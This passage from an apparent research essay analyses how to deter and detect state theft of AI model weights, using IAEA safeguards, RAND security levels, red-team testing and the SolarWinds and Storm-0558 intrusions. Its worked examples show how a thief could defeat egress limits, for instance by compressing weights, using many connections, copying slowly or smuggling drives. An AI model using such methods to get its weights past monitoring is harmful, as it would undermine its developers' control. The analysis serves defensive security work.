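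Baliga and colleagues conclude that seeking too much certainty is usually a mistake. A government considering retaliation against a nuclear-armed state might still reasonably want that certainty. The two examples also show only that better detection can backfire, not how often it does.

If the defender can commit in advance to a policy for retaliating, every attacker in the model attacks less often. But the best policy does not call for harder retaliation after every signal. Once attackers are holding back, a larger share of the remaining alarms are false, so the defender may do better to respond less often to ambiguous ones.

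Two assumptions limit how far these results apply to the Harris proposal. Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender would want to retaliate if it knew who was guilty, whereas a government afraid of escalation might not. They also assume that attackers know how good the defender's detection is. A thief acts on what it *believes* *q* to be, so a secret sensor cannot deter it, even if the sensor can catch it. This is a problem for a project that relies on counterintelligence. If the United States can see a theft coming because it has a source inside the rival's spy service, it could lose that source by advertising the ability.

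A defender may benefit from being somewhat vague about its capabilities, though. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that can send signals about its ability to retaliate, and finds cases in which noisy signals leave the defender better off. A government might similarly try to convince rivals that it can detect a great deal without revealing how.

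### Catching a thief in time

An alarm that comes after the copying is complete can still lead to punishment. An earlier alarm can also stop the theft, which lowers *p*, the thief's chance of success. In the worked example, an early warning that halves *p* from 50% to 25% turns an expected gain of 13 into an expected loss of 12, with no change in the threatened retaliation. Lowering *p* to just below 37% would be enough to produce an expected loss. Without the warning, the defender would have to raise *L* from 60 to above 82 to do so.

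This assumes that the government would retaliate as harshly for a foiled theft as for a successful one. It might not, since a foiled theft does much less harm. If an early warning halved both *p* and the retaliation (from 60 to 30), the thief's expected gain would be 25 − 18 − 1 = 6, and the attempt would be worthwhile again. To get the full benefit of the warning, the government has to be willing to punish a foiled attempt as harshly as a successful one.

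People who guard nuclear sites have worked out in detail what "early enough" means. A handbook on physical protection from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes a design based on detection, delay and response. Detection starts when a sensor or a guard picks up something suspicious, and is complete only when somebody has judged that the alarm is genuine. Delay comes from barriers that slow the intruder down, and response means that guards arrive and stop the intruder. Any barrier eventually gives way, and only the delay after the first detection helps the guards, so a thick wall that nobody is watching gives them no extra time.

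A chapter from a training course, Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), turns this into a calculation. The effectiveness of a site's protection against a particular route is

*P(E) = P(I) × P(N)*

where *P(I)* is the chance that guards interrupt the intruder in time and *P(N)* is the chance that they then win. To find *P(I)*, an analyst locates the critical detection point, the last sensor on the route that still leaves the guards enough time to arrive. Only detection at or before that point counts.

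A hypothetical thief has to get past a fence, a door and a vault, each with a sensor. The thief has 10 minutes left at the fence, 7 at the door and 3 at the vault, and guards take 6 minutes to arrive. The door is the critical detection point, the last place where an alarm brings the guards in time. If the fence sensor catches half of all intruders and the door sensor catches 60% of the rest, the guards arrive in time in 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 80% of cases. The vault sensor can't raise that figure, however good it is, because guards who respond to it arrive three minutes late. If the vault were stronger and took another 4 minutes to open, the thief would have 7 minutes left there, and a vault sensor that caught 95% of intruders would raise the chance of interruption to 99%.

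*Stochastic multi-path vulnerability assessment of a physical protection system* found that the critical detection point shifts when detection and timing vary at random, which gives a wider range of results than the standard method. Having an insider present and variation in the guards' response particularly affected the results.

A Sandia National Laboratories course rates a whole site by its weakest route, much as the security bar depends on the easiest route left open. The course also treats theft differently from sabotage, because a thief has to get out with the material, which gives the defender more chances to intervene.

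Some of this applies well to weights, because the thief has to move a very large file out, which takes time. Copying two terabytes would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but about six months at one megabit per second. A slow link delays a thief as a thick vault door does, which helps as long as somebody is watching it. Software can cut a connection within seconds, much faster than a guard could respond, so an alarm halfway through the copying might still come early enough to stop the theft.

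It carries over badly to algorithmic insights, because a ten-minute conversation leaves hardly any time for an alarm to help.

A project can also stop a theft without knowing who ordered it. Guards can intercept an intruder without learning which government sent them, and a project can disconnect a suspicious machine before it knows who is responsible. In the formula, detection without attribution lowers *p* without raising *q*. Early detection is therefore valuable even to someone who doubts that a government would ever retaliate, and good detection could protect a project mostly through denial rather than punishment.

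### Deterring states with inspections

Another IAEA system, its safeguards, comes closer to what the Harris brothers want. Safeguards are inspections, measurements and other checks on whether states are keeping their promises about the peaceful use of nuclear material. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* says they are meant partly to deter states from breaking the rules "through the risk of early detection". The agency accepts that it cannot give absolute assurance and considers deterrence essentially impossible to quantify, but it expects better detection to deter more.

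To decide what counts as early, the IAEA needs to know how much material matters and how fast a state could use it. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in the process. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon if everything else were ready. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary also gives target times for detecting a sudden diversion, called timeliness goals.

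| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

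These goals applied unless the agency had concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activity, in which case it could allow itself more time.

The aim is to detect a diversion before the state has a bomb, so that other governments have time to act. The goals for detection time mostly match the time a state would need to convert the material into weapon parts, except for metal. A state could convert plutonium metal in 7 to 10 days, but the goal is to detect its diversion within one month. Even this long-established system therefore leaves a gap for the material a state could use fastest.

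For the agency's accounting checks, the 2001 glossary also sets a "high" detection probability at 90% and a "low" one at 20%, and usually limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. Even with 90% detection and 5% false alarms, an alarm leaves a lot of doubt. If one check in a hundred coincided with a real diversion, only about 15% of alarms would be real. Inspectors can investigate discrepancies before they draw a conclusion. An AI project would have to do the same before it accused anyone, and a thief could use that time.

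The agency also learned that guarding known sites is not enough. In the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states with comprehensive agreements, it began to look at each state's nuclear activities as a whole. Edouard Harris similarly suggests watching the adversary's preparations as well as the project's own doors.

The comparison with nuclear material breaks down because weights can be copied. When a state diverts nuclear material, inspectors can find what is missing by counting and measuring. The state has to hide the gap, and the glossary lists ways it might do so, including falsifying records, borrowing material from another facility during an inspection and replacing real fuel with dummy fuel. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the defender has to notice the copying itself or find the copy elsewhere.

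A thief can also use stolen weights much sooner than a state can turn reactor fuel into a bomb, so a one-month detection goal could let the thief run the model for most of the month. Stolen insights could leave the defender months to respond, because the thief may have to train a new model before the insights are of much use. But inspectors can't define a significant quantity of ideas or check whether any are missing, as they can with nuclear material.

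Finding the copy would not necessarily undo the theft either. Inspectors can seal plutonium and check it later, but recovering one copy of the weights does not show how many others exist.

The IAEA also inspects the states that might cheat, with their agreement. A US project could monitor its own buildings and networks, but it would have no right to search Chinese data centres for its weights. Jeremie Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that any deal with China would need a way to verify compliance, and that the necessary hardware does not yet exist. Without inspections, the United States would have to rely on spying to find out whether a rival was running a stolen model.

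A long period without any known theft would not prove that deterrence was working either. The IAEA's handbook on physical protection warns against treating the absence of attacks on a site as proof that its defences deterred them, and when a thief only makes a copy, the owner may not even know whether there has been an attack. In the same interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Jeremie Harris described a former OpenAI researcher's conversation about how anyone knew that China had not stolen the company's work. The answer was that no comparable open-source models had come out of China. That would be some evidence against theft by someone who would publish the model, but a state that wanted a strategic advantage would have strong reason to keep it secret.

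## Which security measures force an intruder to act conspicuously?

A security measure serves the Harris proposal when it forces an intruder to do something noticeable to reach the weights. For example, if a network is disconnected from the internet, a hacker who could have worked from abroad now needs somebody inside the building, and finding that person takes meetings, money and travel.

The table pairs such measures with the traces an intruder would probably leave. Thiergart et al. and Harris and Harris recommend the measures mainly to keep intruders out, so the last column is an inference from what an intruder would have to do.

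| Measure | What an intruder must do | Likely traces |
|---|---|---|
| Network with no outside connection | Enter the building or recruit someone who works there | Approaches to staff, payments, travel |
| Two people for every sensitive action | Recruit or impersonate at least two people | More approaches, any of which somebody may report |
| Vetted and varied suppliers | Infiltrate one or more firms | New owners or hires, altered parts |
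| Remote site with empty land around it | Bring people and equipment where strangers stand out | Vehicles, rentals, repeated visits |
| Known traffic patterns | Imitate normal traffic or depart from it | Unusual volumes, times or destinations |
| Limit on outgoing data | Copy for weeks or months, or carry the data out | Long transfers, devices at the door |

The project can see only some of these traces. Its guards may find a strange device at the door, but they won't see a foreign agent approach an engineer at a conference abroad or buy a supplier's parent company. Without good counterintelligence, stronger security could push the thief's activity to places where nobody is looking.

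### Recruits and suppliers

The SL5 draft requires two people, at least one from the highest level of trust, to approve important operations on a protected model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this with cryptography, for instance by splitting a key so that neither person holds all of it.

A two-person rule can make a spy much more likely to be reported before recruiting enough help, because the spy needs two recruits instead of one. Suppose that one in five employees whom the spy approaches agrees to help, one in five reports the approach, and the rest refuse but say nothing. The spy then has a 50% chance of getting one recruit before anyone reports an approach, but only a 25% chance of getting two. If two in five employees reported approaches, the chance of getting two recruits would fall to 11%. These figures are invented, but they show why training staff to report approaches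 matters too.

The two-person rule is much less useful if a state already has two agents on the staff, because recruitment then leaves no new traces. An intruder might also impersonate the second person by taking over that person's computer. RAND recommends a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that an intruder who has hijacked several machines cannot propose and approve a change overnight.

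Reporting rules can create traces too. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, employees at the top three of five trust levels must report foreign contacts, and those at the top two must also give notice of travel. An employee can still meet a foreign official in secret, but failing to report the meeting is a breach that an investigator can find. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. However, the report covers only employees who were caught, and colleagues may have noticed much less about those who got away.

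An intruder could also get in through suppliers. For links that carry protected data between two sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so a state would have to infiltrate both firms or find flaws in both products. They also extend the security requirements to subcontractors and call for physical inspection of critical parts, including with X-rays, so a thief who alters a component risks leaving evidence in it.

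Vetting works much less well where one firm dominates a market. According to Harris and Harris, the Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature, power and network connections and keep running when the server is off. A state has good reasons to infiltrate such a firm whether or not a government AI project exists. Even if somebody discovers the operation, it does not show that the state is targeting the project, and the state may have paid for it years ago.

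### Empty land and predictable traffic

In a city, spies can disguise their surveillance as ordinary business activity. Harris and Harris therefore recommend new sites far from urban areas, where a van that parks near the fence every week would stand out. Shielding also helps, because it weakens the signals that leak from computers and forces an eavesdropper to bring a receiver closer. However, if most of the staff at a remote site live in one small town, a spy can easily find them.

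It is unclear how much a state could learn from leaked signals. The usual view is that these signals carry too little data for a state to steal the weights directly, and would mainly expose decryption keys. Harris and Harris think it plausible that some states can extract more under certain conditions. They saw a live demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small model from its hardware's power use alone. This was impressive, but far short of copying a large model's weights.

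Inside the network, a record of normal traffic makes unusual traffic stand out. At SL4, RAND wants every communication in the monitoring logs to match one of a small set of well-understood patterns. Anything else raises an alert, and staff either add it to the permitted patterns or treat it as a breach. This could work in a weight enclave, which runs only approved code and has few reasons to send data anywhere. In an ordinary research network, where people try new things every day, it might produce so many alerts that staff stop investigating them.

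A trace is also useless if the intruder can erase it. RAND recommends sending logs to a separate network over a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. It also suggests planting a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee can access, so that anyone who opens the copy sets off an alarm. Many experts, however, think such traps are ineffective.

### A limit on outgoing data

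Weights are much larger than most things that need to leave a secure network. A limit on the rate of outgoing data, also called an egress bandwidth control, takes advantage of this.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. Copying them takes about 23 days at 1 megabyte per second and about 231 days at 100 kilobytes per second. Suppose also that monitoring has an independent 2% chance of detecting the transfer each day. By the same formula as for the separate acts of a secret operation, the chance of catching the thief before the copy is complete is about 37% at the faster rate and 99% at the slower one. Cutting the rate tenfold therefore makes a theft that would probably succeed almost certain to fail, even with the same monitoring.

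This result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table keeps the limit at 100 kilobytes per second and changes one thing at a time.

| What the thief does | Days needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Copies all 2 terabytes | 231 | 99% |
| Compresses the copy to a quarter of its size | 58 | 69% |
| Compresses it to a tenth | 23 | 37% |
| Uses ten connections, each at the limit | 23 | 37% |
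| Copies everything, with a 50% chance of having found a blind spot | 231 | 50% |

A thief can compress the weights before copying them out. A model with 16-bit weights can still work decently with 4-bit weights, which makes the copy four times smaller. Many models also contain partly separate sub-networks, and a thief might gain dangerous capabilities from only some of them. RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their actual size. In this example, a tenfold reduction cancels the whole benefit of the slower rate.

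The limit has to cover all connections combined, so that a thief can't get around it by using several at once. RAND suggests that a system at SL4 should let out no more than about 5% of the weights' size per year, though it says more research is needed to set the threshold accurately. For 2 terabytes of weights, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3 kilobytes per second. A full copy would take 20 years to get out, and a copy one-tenth the size would take two.

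One option at SL3 is to give each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 accounts. If the weights take up 1 terabyte and a thief can compress them tenfold, extracting them would take more than eight years with one account and two months with all 50. A thief in a hurry would therefore have to control dozens of accounts, which is much harder to hide than controlling one.

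In the last row of the table, the thief has a 50% chance of having found a method that the monitoring never detects, so each day no longer necessarily brings a fresh chance of detection. If the method is detectable, the daily chance of detection is 4%, which keeps the average on the first day at 2%. Over 231 days, the defender almost always catches a thief using a detectable method, so slowing the transfer further would not help.

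A thief might also copy more slowly than the limit allows, to blend in with normal traffic. If copying at a tenth of the speed also cuts each day's chance of detection to a tenth, the total risk stays about the same, but the copy takes ten times as long. By the time it is finished, the owner may have replaced the model.

The limit also does not cover removable media. A drive that holds 2 terabytes fits in a pocket, and the SL5 draft requires staff to carry large authorised transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. A thief could try to divert one of these drives or smuggle in a different one. The limit is therefore only as effective as the searches at the door, the ban on personal devices and the supervision of couriers.

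Thiergart and colleagues intend their hardware limit to prevent theft over the network "even if attempts go undetected". It also helps make theft visible, because a thief who cannot use the network has to recruit people or enter the building.

Anthropic's version relies more on detection. The company announced it in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is on Anthropic's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists more than 100 security controls, including software that lets only approved programs run and two-person approval for access to the weights. The company's systems can also block a transfer when unusual traffic suggests that somebody is copying the weights. Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and expected to lower them until a thief would find it very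 difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected, even after breaking into much of the rest of the company's systems.

To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. The announcement does not give the limits, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above for Claude. Anthropic's longer report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), acknowledges that the first version of the protections would almost certainly not be perfect.

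The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. The harm depends on how much data has to leave the enclave. At roughly four bytes per token, a limit of 3 kilobytes per second allows about 800 tokens per second, which could serve a small research group but not millions of customers.

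Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth. A laboratory could move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or remove a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves. It could also send out only the plan for an experiment and have less capable models outside run it. None of this would help if a model with dangerous capabilities became small enough to get out without exceeding the bandwidth limit.

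### The cheapest open route

All these measures achieve little if an easier route stays open. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) had found a flaw at the company. In his assessment, any employee could have used it to copy the weights off the company's servers undetected. He said it went unaddressed for months, and he did not know whether OpenAI had ever fixed it. A remote site and a two-person rule offer almost no protection against an employee who knows about such a flaw.

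Harris and Harris describe sabotage that would cost $20,000 to $30,000 and disable a $2 billion data centre for over six months. Fixing the vulnerability would cost about 0.01% to 0.02% of the price of the building, and one of the former special forces operators thought that simple add-ons would block the cheapest versions of the attack. These are a few people's estimates for one site, but the fix would be an excellent investment even if the attack really costs ten times as much.

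Cheap attacks are also harder to attribute. If an attack costs only $20,000, the suspects include criminal gangs, extremists and every state's proxies, but only a handful of states could carry out one that takes 1,000 people and several years. Security measures that only such a large operation could defeat therefore shorten the list of suspects before investigators have found any evidence.

Closing the cheapest route into a site raises the minimum cost of a break-in only to the cost of the next cheapest route. Suppose the routes cost an intruder $20,000, $200,000, $5 million and $50 million. Closing the $5 million route doesn't raise the minimum until the project has also closed the two cheaper ones, at which point the minimum rises to $50 million. The operators found other critical vulnerabilities at the same data centre, so fixing the cheapest might not have raised the minimum cost very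 much.

### Testing the bar

A project cannot tell from a list of controls how difficult and visible a theft would have to be, because the easiest route may be one that nobody has thought of. Harris and Harris recommend bringing in people who have carried out state operations while a site is still being designed. They suggest starting with a setup as small as a single AI chip, or eight chips with a simulated network. A red team can attack this quickly, and engineers can fix the problems before anyone builds the full version.

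From SL3 upwards, RAND requires these tests to give an elite outside team a substantial budget, the system's design and code, and employee credentials so that it can act as an insider. Testers examine each independent layer of security separately, and if one layer fails, the whole system fails. SL4 also requires repeated attempts to get the weights out and testers with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies.

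Red-team tests mostly measure whether an intruder can get in. To test visibility, the red team should also record when the defenders first noticed something, whether they took it seriously and whom they blamed. Most of the defenders should not know that a test is under way.

If the defenders detect all ten attempts in a test, they could still be missing up to about 26% of such attempts, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they detect all 30 in a larger test, they could still be missing up to about 10%.

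A red team's success is also stronger evidence than its failure. If it gets in undetected for $500,000, an undetected break-in costs at most that much. But a state might still succeed where a red team fails, because a red team cannot threaten an engineer's family or spend five years placing an agent at a supplier.

Exploit prices give another rough measure. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and brokers buy and sell exploits. If an intruder can get through the software that guards the weights with a hypothetical $1 million exploit, that step costs at most $1 million. If a system has several layers that each need a different exploit, the prices add up, so eight layers at that price would cost $8 million. This is within the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation, so software defences alone might not force a state to mount an OC5 operation.

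Market prices for exploits can also mislead, because a state may find its own flaws and use them against many targets. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws in nine years in OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet traffic, and expects capable attackers to hold several unreported flaws at any time. Reusing an exploit costs these attackers little money. The main deterrent is the risk that the defender discovers the flaw and ruins it for other operations, and a broker's price does not reflect that risk.

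### The price in research speed

Many of the measures that make an intruder conspicuous also slow down legitimate work. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, researchers cannot write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, because all code must be tested and signed before it enters. Because outgoing data is limited, a laboratory training one model across several sites might have to carry each day's updates between sites on physical drives, though Thiergart and colleagues call this idea speculative.

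Even SL3 would disrupt current work practices. According to RAND, popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights, which SL3 would not allow. Experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could be secure only if that number fell to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

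Whether strict security is worthwhile depends on how much it slows research and how much it reduces the chance of theft. Suppose a project is 12 months ahead of its rival and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. With a 70% chance of theft, the project would keep an average of 3.6 months of its lead. If strict security delayed research by six months, the project could keep at most six months, so the measures would help only if they cut the chance of theft below 40%. If they delayed research by nine months, at most three months would remain, and the project would be worse off even if theft became impossible.

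Harris and Harris want the government to support tools that make highly secure work more convenient, and they think workable prototypes could be ready within 12 months. Other measures hardly affect researchers. For example, the add-ons that would block a $20,000 attack on a data centre would not delay any experiments, so a project has no good reason to put off installing them.

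## Do larger operations really get noticed?

The Harris proposal works only if the defender notices the traces that a large operation leaves. The defender can look for them inside the project, where guards and software might catch an intruder at work, or inside the rival's organisation, where American spies or hackers might learn of a theft while the rival is still planning it.

If the only sign of a theft on the project's network is one odd login, staff cannot tell whether ten people are behind it or a thousand. Someone has to watch the rival itself to see it gathering people and money, and Edouard Harris mainly relied on this kind of monitoring in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. In the same interview, Jeremie Harris said that the United States can see very little of what happens on Chinese infrastructure. He said satellites might spot a giant computing cluster today, but this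 may become harder as developers learn to spread computing across many sites. A team of hackers in an ordinary office is harder to spot than a giant cluster.

### Watching Cozy Bear

The best public example of watching a rival from within comes from the Netherlands. According to de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, a team at the AIVD, a Dutch intelligence agency, broke into the network of a university building near Red Square in the summer of 2014 and found Cozy Bear, a hacking group that American, British and Israeli specialists had hunted for years. The team also hacked a security camera in the corridor outside the group's room and compared pictures of visitors with those of known Russian spies. They concluded that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, led the group.

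That November the Dutch saw the group preparing to attack the US State Department and told the National Security Agency's liaison officer in The Hague. The Russians got into the department's unclassified network anyway. For 24 hours they kept trying to connect to their malware there, and American defenders kept cutting them off because the Dutch had identified the servers the Russians were using. The Americans eventually won, but first the Russians used their access to send a convincing email to someone at the White House, who typed his login details into a fake website. This got the Russians into the White House's network, including servers that held President Obama's emails.

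A government AI project could hardly hope for better warning than this, and the intruders still reached a second target.

De Volkskrant relied on six anonymous American and Dutch sources, and the AIVD would not respond to its findings. The Independent offers some support, reporting that officials told The Washington Post that an unnamed western agency had hacked the Russians' computers and cameras and alerted the Americans.

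The Dutch case is good evidence for watching the adversary, but it does not show that operations get noticed because they are large. Only about ten people usually worked in the room. The Dutch saw them because a small team had broken into the right network, which de Volkskrant calls something of a "fluke", and they would have seen five people just as well. Their access lasted between 1 and 2.5 years, and even a new firewall can end this kind of access. An OC5 operation can last several years, so a spy service might lose access halfway through.

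American officials also made such help harder to get by telling reporters about the ally's access, partly to prove that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election. This angered the Dutch services, which became much more cautious about sharing intelligence.

### A thousand engineers

A few years later the SVR carried out a much larger operation, described in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. The SVR broke into SolarWinds, a company whose Orion software many government agencies use to manage their networks. The break-in began as early as January 2019. In October 2019 the hackers added harmless code to Orion to check that it would reach the finished product. In March 2020 they began sending out a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer, inside ordinary software updates. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded it, and the hackers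 went on to steal from about 100 organisations. The government did not alert its agencies until December 2020, about 23 months after the first break-in.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that Microsoft had analysed all the engineering steps it could see and concluded that at least 1,000 skilled engineers had worked on them. This is about the headcount that RAND gives for an OC5 operation. If Smith was right, the SVR used about as many people as strong security is supposed to force a thief to use. Yet Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, said that despite the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity effort, nobody had detected the hack until FireEye, a private security firm, announced that somebody had broken into its network.

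The estimate is rough. Smith did not explain how Microsoft calculated the number of people from the engineering steps, and Microsoft had some reason to portray the attacker as formidable because its customers had just suffered a huge break-in. Kurtz (2021), in *Testimony on Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threats*, said the campaign combined techniques that adversaries had used for years, so some of the 1,000 engineers may have done their work long before, for other operations. But even a few hundred engineers would be a large operation, and there is no public sign that anyone noticed them at work beforehand.

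By de Volkskrant's dates, the Dutch had lost their view of the SVR's hackers by early 2017 at the latest. Western services detected an SVR operation of about ten people while the Dutch had that view, and apparently missed one of perhaps a thousand after it was lost. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but in these two, detection depended on access to the rival's network rather than on the size of the operation.

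According to SC Magazine's *Microsoft says it found 1000 plus developers fingerprints on the SolarWinds attack*, the attack came to light through one suspicious event in FireEye's two-factor authentication, the system that asks staff for a second proof of identity when they log in. Even then, Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told the senators that almost 100 investigators worked on the case and ran out of leads before they took apart the SolarWinds update. The backdoor was hidden among the update's 18,000 files and over a million lines of low-level code.

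The US Justice Department had already seen a clue but did not realise how important it was. Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* cites reporting by Wired that in late May 2020 the department noticed one of its servers, which was running a trial version of Orion, communicating with an unfamiliar system.

A government AI project could do better than most of the victims by employing investigators as good as FireEye's and having them follow up every odd login.

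The project would also lack the advantage of being one of many victims, though. SolarWinds came to light partly because the hackers robbed so many organisations, any of which might have noticed. If each of 100 victims had an independent 1% chance of recognising the intrusion, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A thief who broke into only one such organisation would have a 99% chance of going unnoticed. A state that wants one project's weights may need to break into only a few organisations.

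### A cheap alert

In another case, a defender working inside its own systems caught a state spying. In May 2023 a hacking group called Storm-0558 began reading email that Microsoft stored for its customers. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, reports that several sources link the group to China. The group had a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft used to issue digital passes to its email service, so it could forge passes. It got into accounts at 22 organisations and the accounts of more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

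The State Department noticed on 15 June. The next day a custom rule that its staff called "Big Yellow Taxi" set off several alerts. The rule analysed a log of mailbox access that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. Staff ranked the alerts as only moderately serious, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. By then the group had been in some of the mailboxes for at least a month.

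The rule cost the department little more than the licence and some staff time. It reacted to how somebody was opening mailboxes, so it would have caught a lone hacker just as easily as a huge team. The case is a strong argument for good logs and for staff who take alerts seriously, but it gives no reason to expect a larger operation to be easier to detect.

Nobody appears to have noticed the theft of the key itself. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got it, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer that could break encryption. Nine months later it was still investigating and did not know how or when the theft had happened. Microsoft first said publicly that the key had probably leaked in a file that a computer saved when it crashed, then admitted it had found no such file containing the key.

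Stealing the key resembles stealing weights more closely than reading the emails does, because the key and the weights are both valuable secrets that a thief can copy. Microsoft found out only because the group used the key on a system where a customer was keeping logs. Somebody who steals weights can run the model on their own computers, where the owner has no logs. Stealing weights is less worrying in one respect, because the weights of a leading model take longer to copy than a key, which is tiny.

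### How long intruders stay

The newest industry figures come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the security firm's own investigations during 2025. The median intrusion lasted 14 days before detection, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies. Intrusions that used a stealthy backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average.

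In 52% of all cases the victim found the first evidence itself, compared with 43% in 2024. An outsider told the victim in 34%, and the attacker did in the other 14%. Attackers who want a ransom have to announce themselves, so these figures are weak evidence about how spies are detected. The report does not give separate figures for who detects espionage.

According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), spies can stay so long partly because they often hide in network devices such as routers, which usually lack the monitoring software that runs on ordinary computers. These devices also store very little, so investigators find few traces afterwards. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so after a year-long intrusion they may have no record of how it began. An AI project could avoid this problem quite cheaply by keeping its logs for years.

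The amount an intruder could take in 122 days depends on the limit on outgoing data. In the earlier example of 2 terabytes of weights, a thief who compressed the copy to a tenth of its size needed 23 days at 100 kilobytes per second, so 122 days would be enough for five copies. Under the limit RAND suggests for SL4, one such copy would take two years. That is longer than even the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, so a strict limit could give defenders time to find the intruder before the copy was complete, even if detection was slow.

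Mandiant's figures probably make spies look easier to find than they are, because the figures include only discovered intrusions at organisations that then hired Mandiant. Suppose that 100 spies break in, that victims discover 40 of them after a median of 122 days, and that nobody ever finds the other 60. An investigator would report a median of 122 days, even though most of the spies were never caught.

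RAND is more pessimistic, reporting that most advanced persistent threats (skilled, patient intruders such as state hackers) operate for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND concludes that anyone who studies only detected operations will systematically underestimate what states can do.

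Secrecy also hides the defenders' successes. A service that is watching a rival from inside its network has good reason to keep quiet, and the Dutch operation became public only because people talked. Somebody must also have detected the unpublished attacks that the experts mentioned, or the experts would not have known about them. We therefore can't use the public cases to estimate what share of large operations a well-informed government notices, and that share could be higher than SolarWinds suggests.

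### What a state already owns

RAND raises an objection to judging security by the price of an attack. States build up tools and infrastructure and use them many times, so one more attack costs far less than developing the capability did. The low cost of reusing an exploit is one example.

Suppose a state spends $400 million on tools, training and covert networks and uses them in 50 operations, each of which costs another $10 million. That additional cost fits within the budget of an OC4 operation. By the time of a later attack, the $400 million of preparations would have left their traces years earlier, when the state may not have had any AI project in mind. Somebody who priced the first attack at $410 million might therefore wrongly expect new preparations on that scale before the next one.

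RAND's classes avoid this mistake because their budgets exclude the infrastructure and access that a state already has. A project would make the mistake if it set its security bar by the total cost of an attack. It should instead set the bar by how much *new* effort a particular thief would need.

Whether a larger operation gets noticed depends on who runs it. RAND cites a remark by former FBI director Christopher Wray implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. If so, an OC5 operation with 1,000 people would take about one in every 175 of them, and a large service could reassign that many without hiring anyone or opening a new building. RAND also cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. A $1 billion operation spread over four years would take 31% to 63% of that each year, and other North Korean hacking might drop noticeably.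 The Harris proposal could therefore work better against a small state than against China, the rival that the brothers worry about most.

States also keep access in reserve. Longreads' *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply Chain Hack Ever* (2023), an excerpt from a Wired article by Kim Zetter, describes how the investigator Steven Adair and his colleagues threw hackers out of a network. The hackers returned through a backdoor they had planted three years earlier and had not used before. Anyone who started monitoring the network when the break-in began would have missed them planting it.

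An intruder may even get access to a target by accident. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Storm-0558 had probably hacked an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a small company, because of the engineer's experience with 5G mobile networks. Microsoft bought the company in 2020 and gave the engineer a login to its own network, and the hackers then used that login. Microsoft believes this break-in led to the theft of the signing key, though it has no specific evidence. A government AI project would probably take in staff and equipment from several private laboratories, and some of them could already be compromised.

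This objection is strongest against defences that a state can beat with tools it already has. Stockpiled software does not give it a trusted employee inside a particular building, or a second employee who will approve the first one's requests. Unless the state has already placed these people, it has to do the new work of recruiting them.

### Buying stealth

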